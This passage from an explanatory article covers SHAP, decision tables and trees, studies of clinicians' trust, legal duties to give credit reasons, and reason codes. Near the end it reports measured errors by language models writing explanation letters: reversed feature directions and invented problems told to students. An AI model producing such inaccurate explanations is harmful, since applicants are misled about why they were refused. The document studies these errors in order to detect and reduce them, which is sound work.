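Decision trees are easier to read, but a diagram may not be the best way to show one. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues had people answer questions using tables, trees and rules. People answered faster, more accurately and more confidently with tables. A lender could therefore fit a short tree and print it as a table, like the four rows that define the loan model.

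### Trust and preference

Studies of clinicians more often measure what they say about an explanation. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians five patients whom a neural network had flagged as likely to deteriorate. Each patient came with three explanations:

- attributions, computed with Integrated Gradients
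- a counterfactual, which showed changes that would lower the predicted risk
- a rule, which listed conditions that were enough for the prediction

The clinicians rated, from −2 to 2, how much they agreed that each type of explanation increased their trust. The average was 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Attributions also scored highest for understanding. After seeing them, the clinicians made an average of only 0.8 changes per patient to their own ranking of the important features. The network predicted high risk for all five patients and an expert agreed, so the study didn't test whether the explanations would also increase trust in a wrong prediction.

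In a survey in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports a language model wrote from SHAP values increased their trust. The survey did not test whether the cardiologists made better diagnoses.

Presentation affects these ratings a lot. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method that leaves out one feature at a time. Members of the public and medical students said they understood and trusted the simpler method more, but this seemed to be because they preferred text to charts. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), a small study, laypeople's average clarity rating rose from 1.55 for SHAP alone to 2.64 with generic text and 3.28 with text tailored to the case. Clinical experts in *CHiRPE* (2026) gave their highest ratings to charts with written summaries.

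Some readers need help understanding SHAP values. Cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* mostly liked SHAP charts, but one clinician said they didn't know what a SHAP value was. Frequent use doesn't prove that people understand the explanations. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their schedules, but nobody checked whether the nurses interpreted them correctly.

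### Better decisions

In *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery*, Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2018) tested SHAP on a medical task. Their system warns anaesthetists that a patient's blood oxygen may fall dangerously low and shows which factors raise the risk. Five anaesthetists judged the risk from recordings of past operations, and did better with the system than without it. The researchers estimated that anaesthetists anticipate 15% of these events and could anticipate 30% with the system. But the system supplied the predicted risk and the reasons together, so the test can't show how much the reasons contributed.

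In *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) found that SHAP has become the dominant explanation method in anesthesiology and that few hospitals use the prediction models at the bedside.

A larger study has the same limitation. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026) asked 20 physicians to predict how patients with lung cancer would respond to immunotherapy, including whether it would control the disease. Each physician assessed ten patients, first alone and then with a model's predictions and SHAP charts.

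| Predicting disease control | Physicians alone | With the model and SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy | 57% | 65% |
| share of controlled cases identified | 72% | 87% |
| agreement between lung specialists and others (kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) | 0.11 | 0.48 |

The improvement in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Treatment controlled the disease in 65 of the 100 patients, so a physician who answered "yes" for every patient would also have been right 65% of the time. Judging from the figures, the physicians correctly identified only about a quarter of the patients whose disease was not controlled, even with the tool.

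The physicians also had trouble telling good advice from bad. They followed 74.5% of the model's correct suggestions, but the lung specialists also followed 72.2% of its incorrect ones, and the other physicians 63.6%. The greater agreement between the groups may therefore only mean that both followed the same model.

Explanations may not protect people from bad advice if readers don't examine them more closely when the advice looks wrong. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) recorded where physicians looked during simulated cases. They looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they didn't look more at the explanations that came with the unsafe ones. The physicians' ratings of an explanation's usefulness also didn't match how much they looked at it.

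The evidence that SHAP itself improves decisions is weak. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) found 31 evaluations of explanations with users of clinical decision tools, and most were small. A better experiment would give one group the predictions alone and another the predictions with SHAP. It would also include enough wrong predictions to test whether the explanations help people reject them.

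### Legal duties to give reasons

The law may require a lender to give reasons whether or not they improve anyone's decisions. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

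European law requires more explanation of the process. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitled her to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

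The Court suggested that a company could tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. A lender can find this out by rerunning the model with the changed data, but not from SHAP values. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

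Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring. Van den Bulck and colleagues note that the explanation must cover the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so for now the GDPR gives a refused applicant a stronger legal basis for seeking an explanation.

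None of these laws requires SHAP or a decision tree, but they help explain why lenders want reasons that a program computes. If a lender states that debt led to a refusal, it may have to show a court or regulator that debt did count against the applicant. It could produce a decision path or repeat a SHAP calculation, but it would have to test whether a language model's explanation of its own decision was faithful before relying on it. AlMarri and colleagues treat such explanations as unverified, and warn that opaque models can put lenders at risk of breaching regulations and making discriminatory decisions.

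Financial supervisors have not ruled out complex models. In a paper for regulators, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that existing guidance on managing models often covers explainability only implicitly. They suggest that supervisors could accept a less explainable model that performs better if the bank adds suitable safeguards.

### Turning SHAP values into reason codes

American lenders often use reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "length of credit history". A lender can choose them from SHAP values as follows:

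1. Choose the group with which to compare the applicant.
2. Compute her SHAP values and keep the features that lowered her output.
3. Add up the values of features that belong under the same phrase.
4. Rank the totals and report the largest, usually no more than four.

Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose output is below 0.5. An applicant with a low income, high debt and a short history gets 0.1 from the loan model. The table compares her with all applicants and with those who only just pass, whose output is exactly 0.5. The last column shows the output if she changed only that feature.

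| Feature | SHAP value, compared with all applicants | SHAP value, compared with those who just pass | Output after changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| low income | −0.20 | −0.15 | 0.5 |
| short history | −0.15 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| high debt | −0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |

The main reason is income under one comparison and credit history under the other. Regulation B's commentary describes both kinds of comparison for traditional credit scores but requires neither. Two lenders with the same model could therefore give this applicant different main reasons, and both could defend their choice.

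Debt is the reason in the first list most likely to mislead her, because it may be the only one of the three that she can change quickly. If she pays it off, the model's output for her will still be 0.1, because the model uses debt only when income is high. A higher income or a longer credit history would get her approved, but she may be unable to raise her income, and building a credit history takes years.

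Comparing the applicant with those who just pass is the better choice here because it removes debt from the list of reasons. She still can't learn from that list what she can do. The lender could run the model with changes that are realistic for her and report the results separately from the reasons. In this case, the lender would have to tell her that paying off the debt would not be enough.

If the lender uses the loan tree directly, it can read the reasons, "low income, short history", from the applicant's decision path. Debt is not on the path, and this does not depend on a choice of comparison group. For a longer tree, the lender should remove redundant tests before reading the reasons.

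Reason codes from a tree ensemble can also go wrong when several features measure similar things. Suppose three measures of debt each lower an applicant's output by 0.04, and her time in her current job lowers it by 0.10. If the lender adds the three debt values together, debt is the main reason, at 0.12. Otherwise, the main reason is her time in her job. The lender should also use the marginal rule rather than the conditional one, because the conditional rule can give credit to a feature the model never uses, and a notice naming that feature would not describe a factor the lender had considered.

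### Letting a language model write the letter

A reason code is short, and an applicant may want a fuller account. If a tree or tree ensemble makes the decision and a language model only puts the reasons into words, it matters less that the language model cannot explain its own outputs. The language model can still describe the tree or ensemble incorrectly.

Van den Bulck and colleagues measured how often this happens. They used four datasets, covering credit, employment, school results and law school admission, and took from each 100 people for whom a tree ensemble had predicted a bad outcome. Five language models each wrote these people letters of up to 250 words, based on the three features with the largest SHAP values. Another language model extracted the claims from each letter, and a program compared them with the original data.

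| Language model | Feature values correct | Directions correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Getting a feature's direction wrong is the most serious of these errors for an applicant, because it presents a strength as a weakness or the reverse. The percentages are for single features, and each letter covers three, so Claude's rate of 1.4% could mean that up to about 4% of its letters contain a wrong direction. For GPT-4.1, the share could be up to about 17%.

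In 86% of these errors, the letter gave a favourable feature as a reason for the bad outcome. Many involved facts that sound bad but had counted in the applicant's favour. In the German credit data, for instance, having no checking account lowered the predicted risk, but GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. Readers would have had no reason to doubt its explanation.

Other errors arose because the prompt didn't contain the reasons the letter needed. In a third of the student cases, all three top features counted in the student's favour. Two of the language models then invented problems, telling students who had never failed a class that their records showed past difficulties. SHAP explains how far an output is from the average, and a strict cutoff can produce a bad outcome even for someone who does better than average. A lender can reduce this risk by comparing each applicant with those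 who just pass and sending the language model the features that counted against the applicant.

Removing protected attributes such as sex and race from the prompt solves only part of the problem. When the prompt included law school applicants' race, Claude wrote to 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants that race and gender had played no role. This was true, but it took up space in the letters. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the less important features when the prompt included race and 28.0% when it didn't. However, hiding protected attributes made GPT-4o mini invent more feature values for women and younger employees.

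Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend restricting the prompt, requiring a fixed output format and checking the result. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* compares the narrative with the SHAP table, but this check can miss an invented reason such as affordability. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) splits a text into single claims and checks each against a source, which could catch such a reason. A lender using this method could reject any letter with an unsupported claim.

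A letter can also match the SHAP table and still mislead the reader about what the values mean. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a card stating what conclusions the explanation supports. One sample card for a doctor warns that the SHAP chart can't be related to how the prediction behaves. A lender could send an applicant a similar card with her SHAP values.

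Automatic checks make mistakes too. When Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 of their extractions by hand, 94 were correct and six contained errors such as a wrong value or direction. A lender that relied on such a check would still need people to read a sample of the letters. For a notice that lists only a few reason codes, the lender could use a fixed sentence for each code and avoid both the language model and the check.
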